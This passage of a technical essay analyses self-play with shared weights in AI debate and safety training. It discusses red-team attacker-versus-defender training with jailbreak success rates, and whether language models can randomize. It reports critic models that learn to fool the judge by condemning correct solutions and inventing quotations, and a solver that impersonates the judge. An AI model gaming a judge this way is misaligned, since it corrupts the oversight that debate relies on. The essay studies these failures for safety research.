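*Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (2020) calls a policy of this kind a shared equilibrium, meaning that no single agent can gain by switching to another policy while the others keep the shared one. The paper proves that approximate shared equilibria exist in games with a property called extended transitivity. Roughly, this means that improvements move up a ranking of policies instead of cycling, as they do in rock-paper-scissors. The example has such a ranking, because a model with a higher probability of choosing option 1 always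 does better.

Even if no single model is a shared equilibrium, a mixture of models can be. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the weights have only finitely many possible settings. Choosing a model and tossing a coin for roles is therefore a finite game whose payoff changes sign when the players trade places. By Raghavan's result, some probability distribution over models is optimal for both players. Each player must draw its model independently from this distribution, so the two debaters will often have different weights.

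### Knowing the odds and seeing the draw

With shared weights, each debater could in principle calculate the other's probabilities by running its own weights with the other role label. This can't push an optimal debater's expected payoff below the value of the game, because the minimax guarantee holds even if the opponent knows the mixed strategy. But it reveals any mistakes in the probabilities, such as choosing R1 and R2 with equal probability.

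An opponent who sees the actual draw gains more than one who knows only the probabilities. Raghavan describes a game in which one player secretly picks a card numbered 1, 2 or 3 and the other tries to guess it. After each wrong guess, the first player says whether it was too high or too low. The guesser pays 1 for every guess, including the correct one. The first player's optimal strategy is to pick cards 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5. A guesser who knows these probabilities pays at least 1.8 on average, but one who sees the card pays only 1.

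In general, suppose a player chooses action a with probability x(a) and the opponent sees the action before replying with b. The player then gets

sum over a of x(a) × [min over b of u(a, b)].

This is an average of what the player's pure strategies guarantee. It can't be higher than the best of those guarantees, so mixing no longer helps.

In the rebuttal game, if the opponent can see the honest side's draw, the win probability that the honest side can guarantee falls from 2/3 to 1/2. It gets 1/2 by always preparing R1, whereas its original mix would win only 1/3 of the time.

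A partial leak does partial damage. Suppose the liar sees the draw in a share λ of debates, and the honest side can't tell which ones. If the honest side keeps its original mix, it wins at least

2/3 − λ/3

of the time. With a leak in one debate out of ten, that is about 0.633. If the liar sees the draw half the time, the guarantee falls to 1/2, and with more leaks than that, the honest side does better by always preparing R1.

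Simulating the opponent does not reveal its draw. Suppose the liar runs a copy of the honest side with fresh random numbers and uses the argument that would beat the copy. The copy prepares R1 two thirds of the time, but its choice is independent of the real debater's, so the honest side still wins two thirds of the time.

With the checkpoint mixtures from the last section, the program should also pick a checkpoint for each debater separately, so that the draws are independent. If it loads one checkpoint for both sides, Bob has the same weights as Alice, and his strategy can depend on her draw.

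### Equal seeds and greedy decoding

A program that uses the same seed for both debaters links their draws even if neither debater can see the other's. Suppose it draws one number z between 0 and 1 for both sides of the rebuttal game. The honest side prepares R1 if z is below 2/3 and R2 otherwise. The liar uses L1 if z is below 1/3 and L2 otherwise. Each has exactly its equilibrium probabilities, but together they produce:

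- R1 against L1 when z is below 1/3
- R1 against L2 when z is between 1/3 and 2/3
- R2 against L2 when z is above 2/3

The honest side wins (1 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 5/6 of the time, instead of 2/3. If the liar instead uses L2 when z is below 2/3 and L1 otherwise, it plays each lie with the same probability as before, but now makes the best reply to every draw. The honest side then wins only 1/3 of the time, the same as if the liar had seen which rebuttal the honest side had prepared.

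The order in which a sampler lists a model's options can therefore decide the result. Training with equal seeds could reward the liar for wording its arguments so that they produce the favorable order. The debaters can safely share a random number generator if they receive different numbers and can't predict each other's.

With greedy decoding (sampling at temperature 0), a debater's next statement isn't random, so an opponent that has the same weights and knows the context can predict it exactly. The opponent may not even need to simulate the debater, because training against one that always prepares R1 will teach it to use L2. A private random string in the debater's context prevents exact prediction, because the opponent can't reproduce a context it can't see.

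Self-play scores may not reveal either problem. In rock-paper-scissors without role labels, two greedy copies always choose the same action, and so do two sampled copies with the same seed. Every game is therefore a draw, and the average payoff is 0, the same as at equilibrium. But if the greedy copies always play rock, an opponent that plays paper wins every game.

### Sharing activations

Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater read the activations (the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text) from the other's earlier steps. The two debaters would then in effect be a single agent competing against itself. Each would treat the other's activations as fixed inputs, so that training wouldn't shape one debater's activations to manipulate the other.

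Their case for this starts from limited computing power. Two chess players can both see the board but not each other's thinking. Since neither can calculate everything, the game somewhat resembles an imperfect-information game. Sharing activations would reveal some of that thinking, which should make near-perfect play easier to learn. They also argue that it would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". In a game of perfect information, players with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from sharing activations.

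Sharing can expose the outcome of a random draw only after the draw takes place. The activations just before the program samples a token determine that token's probabilities, but not which token the program will draw. If the token is part of Alice's private reasoning, her later activations depend on it and may reveal it.

In a turn-taking debate without private reasoning, sharing activations reveals nothing new about either debater's random draws, because earlier draws are already in the transcript and later ones haven't happened. This setup is close to the debate that Irving and colleagues describe, where debaters with enough computing power don't need to randomize.

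Debaters who keep secrets do worse if their opponents can read their activations. If the honest side chooses a rebuttal in its private reasoning and the liar reads the resulting activations, the honest side's guarantee falls from 2/3 to 1/2. In the game with the two large primes, Alice would never win if Bob could read the primes from her activations.

Sharing can also help the honest side. If the liar commits to an argument first and the honest side can read its choice, the honest side wins every time. If a coin toss decides who commits first, both sides know the result, and the second side reads the first side's choice, the honest side can guarantee an average of (1/2 + 1)/2 = 3/4, up from the 2/3 it gets when both choices stay secret. This gain depends on the payoffs. In matching pennies, the second player would always win, so a random order would leave the average at 0. Designers could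 get the same 3/4 without sharing activations by making the choices public in a random order.

Detecting a lie also doesn't help much if the judge needs to see a refutation. In the obfuscated argument about prime numbers, the liar may know that the number has a factor without knowing where it is. Its activations could then reveal that its conclusion is false, but not which subclaims to challenge. Sharing would help more when the liar knows where its argument is weak, because the opponent could attack that point.

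Designers could limit this drawback by sharing only activations that the model computes from the role label and the public transcript, without any private reasoning. These would reveal each debater's probabilities but none of its hidden draws. They might also reveal less about a lie the debater had planned in private.

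## Does self-play with shared weights move toward an equilibrium?

Self-play with shared weights doesn't reliably move toward an equilibrium. Each training step adds together two weight changes, one that would help Alice and one that would help Bob. If they cancel, the model stops learning even though each side could still improve. A role label usually prevents exact cancellation, but the two sides may still slow each other's learning. The clearest failures in debate experiments so far have other causes, such as a judge that the critic can fool.

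### What each role contributes

Let θ stand for the shared weights, and let u(a, b) be Alice's expected payoff when she uses weights a and Bob uses weights b. Bob's payoff is −u(a, b). The gradient of a payoff lists how fast it changes as each weight changes, so a small step along the gradient raises the payoff as fast as possible. In self-play, each role contributes the gradient of its own payoff with the opponent held fixed:

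gA = the gradient of u(a, θ) with respect to a, at a = θ

gB = the gradient of −u(θ, b) with respect to b, at b = θ

The training program then changes θ by a small multiple of gA + gB.

The program estimates these gradients from sampled debates. For each statement by Alice or Bob, it computes the gradient of the statement's log-probability and multiplies it by that speaker's payoff. On balance, this makes the winner's statements more likely and the loser's less likely. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) use this update to train one language model on both sides of zero-sum games.

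Each player's gradient has to be computed with the opponent held fixed. Changing θ changes both players, and whatever helps Bob hurts Alice, so the full gradient of Alice's payoff is gA − gB and the full gradient of Bob's is gB − gA. These sum to zero for any weights, so a program that added them would never learn anything.

With the correct update, training stops where gA + gB = 0. At an equilibrium between players with separate weights, neither player can gain from a small change, so gA and gB are normally both zero. But the sum is also zero when gA and gB are equal and opposite.

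### Matching pennies without role labels

In matching pennies, if the matching side plays heads with probability p and the mismatching side with probability q, the matching side's expected payoff is

u(p, q) = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

The matching side's payoff changes at a rate of 2(2q − 1) as p rises, and the mismatching side's payoff changes at −2(2p − 1) as q rises. Without role labels, both copies of the model have the same probability of heads, so p = q and the two rates add up to zero.

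Suppose the model plays heads with probability 0.9 in both roles. As the probability of heads increases, the matching side's expected payoff rises at a rate of 1.6 and the mismatching side's falls at the same rate. These effects cancel in the shared weights, so the average update is zero, even though the mismatching side earns −0.64 and could earn 0.8 by always playing tails. Noise in the sampled games may make the probability wander, but the average update doesn't move it toward the equilibrium at 0.5. Averaging over checkpoints helps when the strategy cycles during self-play, but not when the model stays at 0.9.

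The rebuttal game behaves differently. Let s be the probability of option 1 on both sides. The honest side's payoff changes at a rate of −0.5 + 1.5s and the liar's at a rate of 1 − 1.5s. These rates sum to 0.5 for every s, so training always raises s toward 1, the normalized equilibrium from the last section. At s = 0.9, for example, the liar would gain from a lower s at a rate of 0.35, but the honest side would gain from a higher s at a rate of 0.85, so training raises s and makes the liar play worse.

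If both sides choose from the same numbered list of actions and have no role labels, the update to the shared weights depends only on how the payoff table changes when the players swap actions. In matching pennies, heads against tails gives the same payoff as tails against heads, so the two sides' gradients cancel and the model learns nothing. In rock-paper-scissors, swapping the actions reverses the payoff, so the two gradients are identical and reinforce each other. The model can then learn, though it may cycle instead of settling at the equilibrium.

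### How a role label removes the cancellation

Suppose the model has two weights, s and r. Its log-odds of heads are s + r when it plays the matching side and s − r when it plays the mismatching side, so s affects both roles alike and r is the effect of the role label.

Start again with heads at 0.9 in both roles, so r is 0. A small rise in the log-odds raises the probability at a rate of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The update to each weight is then

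for s: 0.09 × 1.6 − 0.09 × 1.6 = 0

for r: 0.09 × 1.6 + 0.09 × 1.6 = 0.288

So r grows, and the mismatching side begins to play tails more often. As long as both sides sometimes play each action, both updates are zero only when each side plays heads half the time. Training may not settle there, because the two sides' strategies may keep cycling.

The same reasoning applies to larger models. Suppose some small change in the weights would raise Alice's payoff without affecting Bob's probabilities. That change has a positive effect through gA and none through gB, so the sum of the gradients can't be zero. Training therefore can't get stuck at a point where either side has such an improvement. Separate weights guarantee that any small improvement for one side leaves the other side's probabilities unchanged, but with shared weights and a role label, this depends on whether the model can change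 one role without changing the other.

A label can also be present but have little effect. If r has only a tenth of its previous effect on the log-odds, its gradient is a tenth as large and each unit of change in r moves the log-odds a tenth as far, so the roles separate at a hundredth of the speed. A large model may therefore take a long time to learn both sides of an equilibrium even if it can represent them.

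### A separate baseline for each role

Training programs usually subtract a baseline, an estimate of the player's expected payoff, from the raw payoff. They then multiply the gradients by the difference, which is called the advantage. *SPIRAL* keeps a separate baseline for each role in each game, using a moving average of that role's recent payoffs.

Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and Alice wins 80% of debates. Her average payoff is 0.6 and Bob's is −0.6. A baseline shared by both roles would be 0, so the program would reinforce most of Alice's statements and discourage most of Bob's, whether or not they were good. With a separate baseline for each role, the advantages are 0.4 for Alice and −0.4 for Bob when Alice wins, and −1.6 for Alice and 1.6 for Bob when Bob wins. The program therefore learns more from unexpected results than from expected ones.

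In the *SPIRAL* experiments, models trained without these separate baselines stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps. With the baselines, training on tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker (a very small poker game) raised one 4-billion-parameter model's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%. But these benchmarks don't measure exploitability, so the gain doesn't show that the model came closer to equilibrium play. The loss of written reasoning isn't clear evidence against shared weights either, because two separate models would normally have separate baselines too.

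Using a separate baseline for each role reduces noise but leaves the average update unchanged. A role's probabilities always add up to 1, so subtracting a constant from all its payoffs doesn't change its average gradient. In matching pennies without role labels, a model that plays heads with probability 0.9 would still stay there.

### Self-play for safety training

The main dispute about shared weights concerns safety training with the attacker and defender from the last section. Their game resembles a very short debate judged by a classifier. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, Self-RedTeam. One model plays both roles, with different instructions and private reasoning in each.

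Liu and colleagues base their theoretical argument on a zero-sum game in which the defender gets a negative payoff for an unsafe answer and always gets 0 for a refusal. The defender can guarantee 0 by refusing everything. At a Nash equilibrium, therefore, no prompt can give it a negative payoff, because the attacker would switch to that prompt and the defender would then do better by refusing. They conclude that a defender at equilibrium answers every prompt safely.

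For a sampled defender, this argument covers only the average payoff on each prompt. Suppose there is a prompt the attacker never uses, and the defender would answer it unsafely half the time, for a payoff of −1, and helpfully the other half, for a payoff of 1. The average is 0, so the attacker has no reason to switch to this prompt, and the pair can still be an equilibrium even though half of the defender's answers to the prompt would be unsafe.

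The training rewards differ somewhat from the game in the proof. Half of the attacker's starting prompts are harmless, and the defender loses points if it refuses a harmless request. Both roles also earn points for a correct format, and the attacker earns points for keeping the original intent of its prompt. For each role, the program subtracts the average advantage and divides by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues found this step "critical" for learning from opposite rewards. In a zero-sum game, the two roles' payoffs have the same standard deviation, so the division wouldn't favor either side. With the extra rewards, it can change how much each role counts in the sum.

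Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, self-play reduced the share of successful attacks from one set of adversarial prompts from 74.2% to 37.2%. Training only the defender on a fixed set of attacks reduced it to 50.5%. Both runs also included ordinary training on example answers, which preserved the model's general abilities. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker used no tactic in more than 30% of its attacks. So an opponent that adapts seems to help even when it shares the defender's weights, but these comparisons don't show whether one with separate weights would help more.

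### The case for separate adapters

La Malfa and colleagues object that when two roles share weights, neither can adapt without changing the other. They expect the shared weights to settle into a compromise in which neither role is as strong as it could be.

Their equation for the sum of the two roles' gradients describes the method correctly, but it doesn't follow from their definitions. They define each role's objective as its expected payoff when both roles use θ. Because the payoffs are opposite, the gradients of these objectives sum to zero for any weights. The sum in their equation isn't always zero, because it includes only the defender's effect on the defender's payoff and the attacker's effect on the attacker's. These are the gradients with the opponent held fixed, which Self-RedTeam also uses.

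The mismatch matters in their next step, where they ask how updating only the defender affects the attacker. They say this depends on whether the gradients of the two objectives point in similar directions. Under their definitions, one side gains what the other loses, so the gradients always point in opposite directions and comparing them adds no information.

The gradients with the opponent held fixed give a more useful answer. Call them gD for the defender and gA for the attacker, and write gA·gD for their inner product, which is positive when they point in broadly similar directions. After a small update of size η for the defender alone, the defender's payoff changes by about

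η(gD·gD − gA·gD).

The first term is the defender's improvement against a fixed attacker. The second is the interference from sharing weights, which is zero if the roles have separate weights. When gA·gD is positive, the update also improves the attacker, so the defender gains less. When it is negative, the update makes the attacker worse, so the defender seems to improve more than it does. In matching pennies without role labels, an update for one side raises its payoff twice as fast as it would against a fixed opponent, because the update also makes the opponent easier to beat.

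In self-play, both sides' updates happen together. The change in the defender's payoff is then about

η(gD·gD − gA·gA),

because the two interference terms cancel. This is the same formula as for separate weights, so win rates during self-play may look normal even when the two roles are holding each other back.

La Malfa and colleagues' method, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, avoids interference by freezing the original model and training a separate adapter for each role. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that modifies the frozen model's calculations. Their adapters add 0.9% to 3.3% to the parameter count. Training each role changes only that role's adapter, so the attacker's and defender's gradients can't cancel.

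They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 against the original models and against models trained with Self-RedTeam. In the table, lower is better for successful attacks and higher is better in the last two columns.

| Model | Successful attacks, WildGuardTest | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Average on five reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3B, original** | 28.2% | 94.9% | 96.0% | 74.5% |
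| **3B, Self-RedTeam** | 23.4% | 88.5% | 93.2% | 67.1% |
| **3B, adapters** | 12.2% | 72.1% | 95.2% | 73.8% |
| **7B, original** | 27.9% | 89.7% | 91.2% | 85.0% |
| **7B, Self-RedTeam** | 17.8% | 72.6% | 88.8% | 81.8% |
| **7B, adapters** | 16.9% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 84.7% |
| **14B, original** | 14.6% | 84.5% | 98.4% | 87.4% |
| **14B, Self-RedTeam** | 11.6% | 66.1% | 96.8% | 87.8% |
| **14B, adapters** | 13.1% | 70.6% | 96.8% | 87.4% |

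The adapters have a clear advantage at 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion the attack results are mixed, and at 14 billion Self-RedTeam does better on both sets of attacks. We would expect this if larger models have more capacity to keep the roles separate. But La Malfa and colleagues also suggest that retraining all of a small model's weights made it forget some earlier abilities, which would explain the drop in its reasoning score without any conflict between the roles.

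The attackers' results are stronger evidence. La Malfa and colleagues tested each attacker on 100 harmful requests against the original model of the same size. At 3 billion parameters, the Self-RedTeam attacker succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 35% for the attacker with its own adapter. At 7 billion, the rates were 9% and 24%. Both differences are more than twice their standard errors, so they are probably not due to chance. At 3 billion parameters, though, part of the gap arose because the Self-RedTeam attacker often failed to write a complete prompt.

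When the two methods played each other, Self-RedTeam attackers beat the adapter-trained defenders 6% of the time at both sizes, while adapter-trained attackers beat the Self-RedTeam defenders 17% and 18% of the time. Both the attacker and the defender differ between these matchups, so the results don't show which one caused the gap.

The experiment also changes more than weight sharing between the roles. Self-RedTeam retrains the whole model, while the new method trains only small adapters and uses a different learning rate for each role. Training one shared adapter with role labels would be a fairer comparison. The adapter results also use different settings at each model size. With smaller adapters and the same number of steps, attacks on the 3-billion-parameter model succeeded 19.6% of the time on WildGuardTest, much closer to Self-RedTeam's 23.4%.

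Separate adapters don't guarantee stable training either. In one run, a 7-billion-parameter model seemed fine after 50 steps but had collapsed by step 100. It then answered only 3.2% of harmless requests properly, and attacks on WildGuardTest succeeded 80.7% of the time.

### Critics that learn to fool the judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their debate training with a concurrent experiment from 2026, which used a propose-critique-decide protocol. Copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, played a proposer who solved a mathematics problem and a critic who argued against the solution. The researchers ran eight debates per question and subtracted each role's average reward for that question from its reward in each debate. The two judges were Llama 3.1 8B, which is weaker than the debaters, and the debaters' own model.

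With the weaker judge, debate training raised the accuracy of the proposals more than training without a critic, but less than training on the correct answers. With the stronger judge, the methods gave similar results. These comparisons come from a single random seed, so they are preliminary.

In the longer version of the debate, where the proposer could reply and the critic spoke last, the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, even correct ones. Sometimes it first agreed with the proposer and then condemned the solution in its final turn. After about 50 steps, the weaker judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The same happened more slowly with the stronger judge.

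This failure doesn't require shared weights, because a critic with its own weights would have the same incentive. The critic gets more reward when the judge rejects a proposal, whether or not the proposal is right, and it has the last word. The problem also developed at different speeds with weaker and stronger judges, even though the debaters shared weights in both cases.

The proposals kept improving even as the judge got worse, which makes sense because the program calculated advantages by subtracting the proposer's average reward. If the judge rejects 90% of correct proposals and 98% of incorrect ones, a correct proposal still earns 0.08 more on average than an incorrect one, so training favors correct proposals even when the average reward is low. The proposer would stop learning only if the judge treated correct and incorrect proposals alike.

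Kenton and colleagues obtained better verdicts with a stronger setup. They suspect that the debaters in the other experiment could already solve most of its problems, which led that experiment's researchers to limit each debater's reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used a model that had more left to learn, and they limited the length of critiques. Their judge stayed reliable for much longer than when the solver trained alone.

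Their experiments also provide evidence about causes. The solver that trained alone had no opponent, and so no conflict between roles, but it learned to exploit the judge anyway. After 30% of training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge in debates, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. Giving Alice a turn to reply partly made up for the weaker judge.

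In another test, they trained only Bob on a fixed set of Alice's solutions and used the correct answers to set his reward. Bob quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. But when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, he improved slowly. Alice wasn't training, so her updates couldn't have interfered with his. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy.

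### Does debate self-play settle down?

Kenton and colleagues matched each checkpoint against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training, because steady win rates can hide cycling. Alice improved against a fixed Bob for about the first 40% of training, and Bob improved against a fixed Alice for about the first 25%. After those points, they found no consistent improvement and no clear cycles.

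This result is some evidence that the debaters' strategies stabilized, but not that they reached an equilibrium. The opponents came from nearby points in the same run, so the test could miss slow cycles and strategies that neither side had tried. A model that kept playing heads with probability 0.9 in matching pennies would pass easily, because all of its checkpoints would play the same way.

Sharing weights may also have slowed training. Kenton and colleagues kept the two-player game stable by using a learning rate a quarter of the one used in single-player training, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. They mention that Alice and Bob may interfere with each other's learning, but separate weights would double the memory. The lower learning rate doesn't prove interference, since two separate models adapting to each other can also be unstable.

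Another way to avoid conflict is to stop rewarding the two sides for opposite results. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains a single model to solve problems and to judge between different answers in a debate. For problem solving, each response earns 1 if its final answer is correct and −1 if it isn't, so one response can succeed without another failing. But this method needs verified answers, while debate is mainly for questions where nobody can supply them. It also gives up the zero-sum game that debate's equilibrium guarantees depend on.

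### A failure with separate weights

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested prover-estimator debate, where the estimator judges how likely the prover's subclaims are to be true. They kept a separate copy of the weights for each role. Their main experiments used a 1-billion-parameter model on reading-comprehension questions. Larger language models checked the final subclaims and supplied the labels for training.

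Neither role learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate from a larger model its probabilities were all close to one half. The prover's rewards were mostly negative, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters didn't clearly improve either.

Guan and Hou describe this as convergence to degenerate strategies, and they argue that gradient-based training may fail to find the equilibria in debate theory. But the prover's probabilities barely moved from those of the original model, which suggests the simpler explanation that it had hardly begun to learn. Its results therefore can't show which strategy more successful training would reach.

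Each role had its own weights, so the two roles' gradients couldn't have canceled. The failure more likely came from the small models, the unreliable labels and the lack of any direct reward for sensible subclaims. Guan and Hou acknowledge all three limitations, although they also call the failure structural rather than a result of scale or implementation.

### Testing for interference

A developer could look for cancellation by measuring gA and gB separately. If self-play has stopped because the roles are in conflict, both gradients will still be substantial, about equal in length, and opposite in direction. If both gradients are close to zero, the shared weights aren't stopping further progress, though the model may still be far from an equilibrium.

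The developer would next run Buhl and colleagues' test, which trains Bob further against a fixed Alice, using a copy of the model so that Alice's weights don't change. In the matching pennies example, this would raise the mismatching side's payoff from −0.64 to nearly 0.8. To find out whether sharing weights was responsible, the developer would also need to repeat the original training with separate weights and the same judge, data and learning rates.

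## Do current models randomize well enough across a dialogue?

Current models usually don't randomize well on their own, but they do much better with a source of random numbers. To play a mixed strategy over several turns, a debater has to choose actions with the right probabilities at a single turn and keep later turns consistent with a choice it hasn't revealed. When told to choose between two actions with given probabilities, most models pick the likelier action almost every time. When told to pick a secret, models often don't settle on one until someone asks for it, although this is less of a problem than it sounds.

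### Hitting a stated probability

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models to choose between two letters, picking one with probability π and the other with probability 1 − π. Foster used nine values of π, from 1/100 to 99/100, and varied the letters and their order across 12 versions of each prompt. For each π, Foster collected 480 answers from each of three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and 120 from each of three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash).

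With reasoning on and unequal probabilities, four of the six models chose the more likely letter in every answer. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 answers, where correct sampling would have produced about 166. Nemotron chose it in 46 of 3,840, instead of about 666. With equal probabilities (π = 1/2), Luna chose the letter named in the instruction 84% of the time. Gemini chose that letter 35% of the time when the prompt listed it first and 67% when it came second, for an average of 51%.

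This would hurt the honest side in the rebuttal game, where it should prepare R1 with probability 2/3. At π = 2/3, all six models chose the named letter at least 98.8% of the time. A debater that prepared R1 that often could guarantee itself a win only about half the time, instead of two thirds.

Sampling at temperature 1 didn't help, because it varied the wording of the reasoning but almost never changed its conclusion. Without reasoning, Qwen missed the target by an average of 9.1 percentage points, compared with 18.4 with it. But Gemma still always chose the more likely letter when the probabilities were unequal, and Nemotron chose the named letter 56% of the time even when π was 1/100. Raising the temperature made the answers to each prompt more varied, but none of the open-weight models matched the stated probabilities.

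Foster then offered the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1. They almost always used it correctly, for example by choosing the named letter if the number was below π. The average miss fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points, about what chance alone would produce in samples of this size. At π = 2/3, the models chose the named letter 65% to 70% of the time. With those frequencies, the honest side in the rebuttal game could guarantee at least 0.65 out of a possible 0.667.

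### Choosing the probabilities in a game

In a game, a player also has to work out which probabilities to use. Foster tested this with a version of matching pennies. The first player wants to match the second, and a multiplier k raises the first player's prize for matching on an action called Top. At equilibrium, the first player chooses Top half the time whatever k is, because its mix has to leave the second player indifferent between its two actions, and the second player's prizes don't depend on k.

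With k = 8 and reasoning on, the models chose Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time. Human subjects in an earlier experiment chose it 96% of the time.

At k = 2 there is no extra prize and the game is ordinary matching pennies. As the first player, every model chose whichever action the prompt listed first in at least 348 of 360 answers, or 1,432 of 1,440 for the open-weight models. The models' overall frequencies were close to the equilibrium 50% only because Foster had varied the order of the actions. An opponent who knew the prompt could win nearly every game. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the models' exploitability was at least 0.93 out of a possible 1.

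Many of the models could work out the equilibrium. Foster read a random sample of 68 replies for k = 4 and k = 8. In every sampled reply from Gemma and Qwen, the model worked out the equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it would be flipping a coin at equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (2024) had already reported that a model could state the equilibrium of matching pennies but not play it.

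Picking one action is reasonable if the opponent plays its equilibrium strategy, because both actions then earn the same on average and a player gains nothing by mixing. But the opponent may not play that way, and a model that reasons its way to the same action every time is easy to predict, especially for an opponent with the same weights.

The table shows results with reasoning on. Foster measured an opponent's gain by using half of a model's replies to each prompt to choose the opponent's best action, then scoring that action against the other half. The gain is a percentage of what the opponent would earn at equilibrium, averaged over both roles and all values of k.

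| Model | Average miss on stated probabilities, no tool | With tool | Opponent's gain in the game, no tool | With tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | 16.8 points | 2.1 points | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | 18.7 points | 2.7 points | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 15.5 points | 3.0 points | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 17.6 points | 0.9 points | 24.1% | 11.1% |
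| **Qwen3.8 27B** | 18.4 points | 1.4 points | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| **Nemotron 3.5 Lightning** | 18.7 points | 1.0 points | 56.2% | 13.7% |

With the tool, the gains against Haiku and Luna are too small to distinguish from zero. The other four models remain exploitable, partly because they don't always use the tool. Gemma requested a random number in 98% of its decisions at k = 2, but in only 7% at the higher values of k. (These gains aren't exploitabilities in the strict sense. When k is above 2 the game isn't zero-sum, so the opponent's gain can differ from the model's loss.)

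The prompts in this game didn't mention randomizing or tell the models to maximize their earnings, and Foster didn't train the models on the game. Debate training rewards a model for winning and directly changes the probabilities of its statements, without any instruction to randomize. The results therefore show how these models behave by default, not what their weights could represent after training.

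### When earlier choices are in view

In a debate, a model can see its own earlier statements. Foster tested how this affects randomization by having models make ten choices in a row, with their previous choices in the prompt. At π = 1/2, five of the six models chose each letter about half the time, but they did so by switching letters 80% to 99% of the time. An opponent who always predicted a switch would win 80% to 99% of the rounds after the first, for an average payoff of 0.6 to 0.98 per round.

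At π = 1/3, Gemma seemed to choose the named letter a fixed number of times per sequence. It chose that letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, while independent draws would produce that count in about 12 of 48.

*Failure to Mix* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which a model's second answer within one output seems to compensate for its first. Asking for many answers and keeping the last or a random one may therefore not produce the target distribution.

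*Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) is more positive about models' ability to generate samples. In some cases, the samples matched the target distribution more closely than those from a true random sampler. In a game, though, this may be a weakness, because such a close match suggests that later choices compensate for earlier ones, a pattern an opponent could learn to predict.

### Computing a choice from a random string

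A model can also supply its own random number. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tell the model to write a random string and then calculate its choice from that string.

A common method is to add up the numerical codes of the characters and take the remainder after division. For example, the characters in "k7Q" have the codes 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 0. In the rebuttal game, the honest side could prepare R1 if the remainder is 0 or 1 and R2 if it is 2, which gives R1 a probability of about 2/3.

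The characters don't have to be perfectly random. Suppose a model chooses each character independently, and its code is even with probability 0.7. The probability that the sum of n codes is even then differs from one half by

0.5 × 0.4^n.

This is 0.2 for one character but about 0.00005 for ten. Misaki and Akiba prove a general version of this result for independent characters. They also prove that a randomly chosen hash function, a more elaborate way of turning a string into a number, can work when each character depends on earlier ones.

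They tested five models from 2024 and 2025 in ten runs of 100 answers each. One task was to flip a coin that lands heads with probability 0.3. Their error measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (multiplied by 1,000 here), is zero when the observed frequencies match the target exactly. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o's error was 117.28 in every run, which is the score for answering "tails" every time. With the random string, it fell to 9.59, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 13 percentage points. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the error fell from 69.58 to 1.51. An ordinary random number generator scored 1.93, so DeepSeek-R1's remaining error was no larger than expected from chance.

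Misaki and Akiba also had a model play rock-paper-scissors against ten strong bots in 100-game matches. The bots could see all the earlier moves, but the model couldn't. With the random string, the model's average score was close to zero. It did worse when the prompt only told it to choose randomly, and it lost consistently when it could choose however it liked. The score near zero doesn't show that the strategy is unexploitable, since a better opponent might find a pattern that these bots missed.

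Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters may get the method's arithmetic wrong, and a model that uses only the first character of its string inherits any bias in that character. The randomness still comes from the sampler, so a model at temperature 0 writes the same string whenever it receives the same prompt. In a debate, the model would have to write the string in its private reasoning, because an opponent who saw it could do the same calculation.

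### Secrets that the model hasn't chosen

The second ability concerns choices that later turns depend on. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) discuss a game of twenty questions in which a user tells a model to think of an object without naming it. They argue that the model doesn't commit to an object at the start but produces each answer to fit the earlier ones. If the user gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well.

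This could still be a correct behavioral strategy. In the earlier example of the 20 studies, Alice could invent her answers as she went, using Kuhn's conditional formula, and still name each study as often as if she had picked one in advance.

Regenerating a reply shows what the model would have said in a different play of the game. An opponent sees only one play, so the model only has to avoid contradicting itself within that play and give each answer with the right probability.

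### Do the "yes" probabilities add up to one?

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested those probabilities in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. They told a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then asked whether the number was a particular one. They did this 200 times for each number, starting a new conversation every time.

If an honest player thinks of each number i with probability q(i), it says yes to a first question about i with probability q(i). These probabilities must add up to one:

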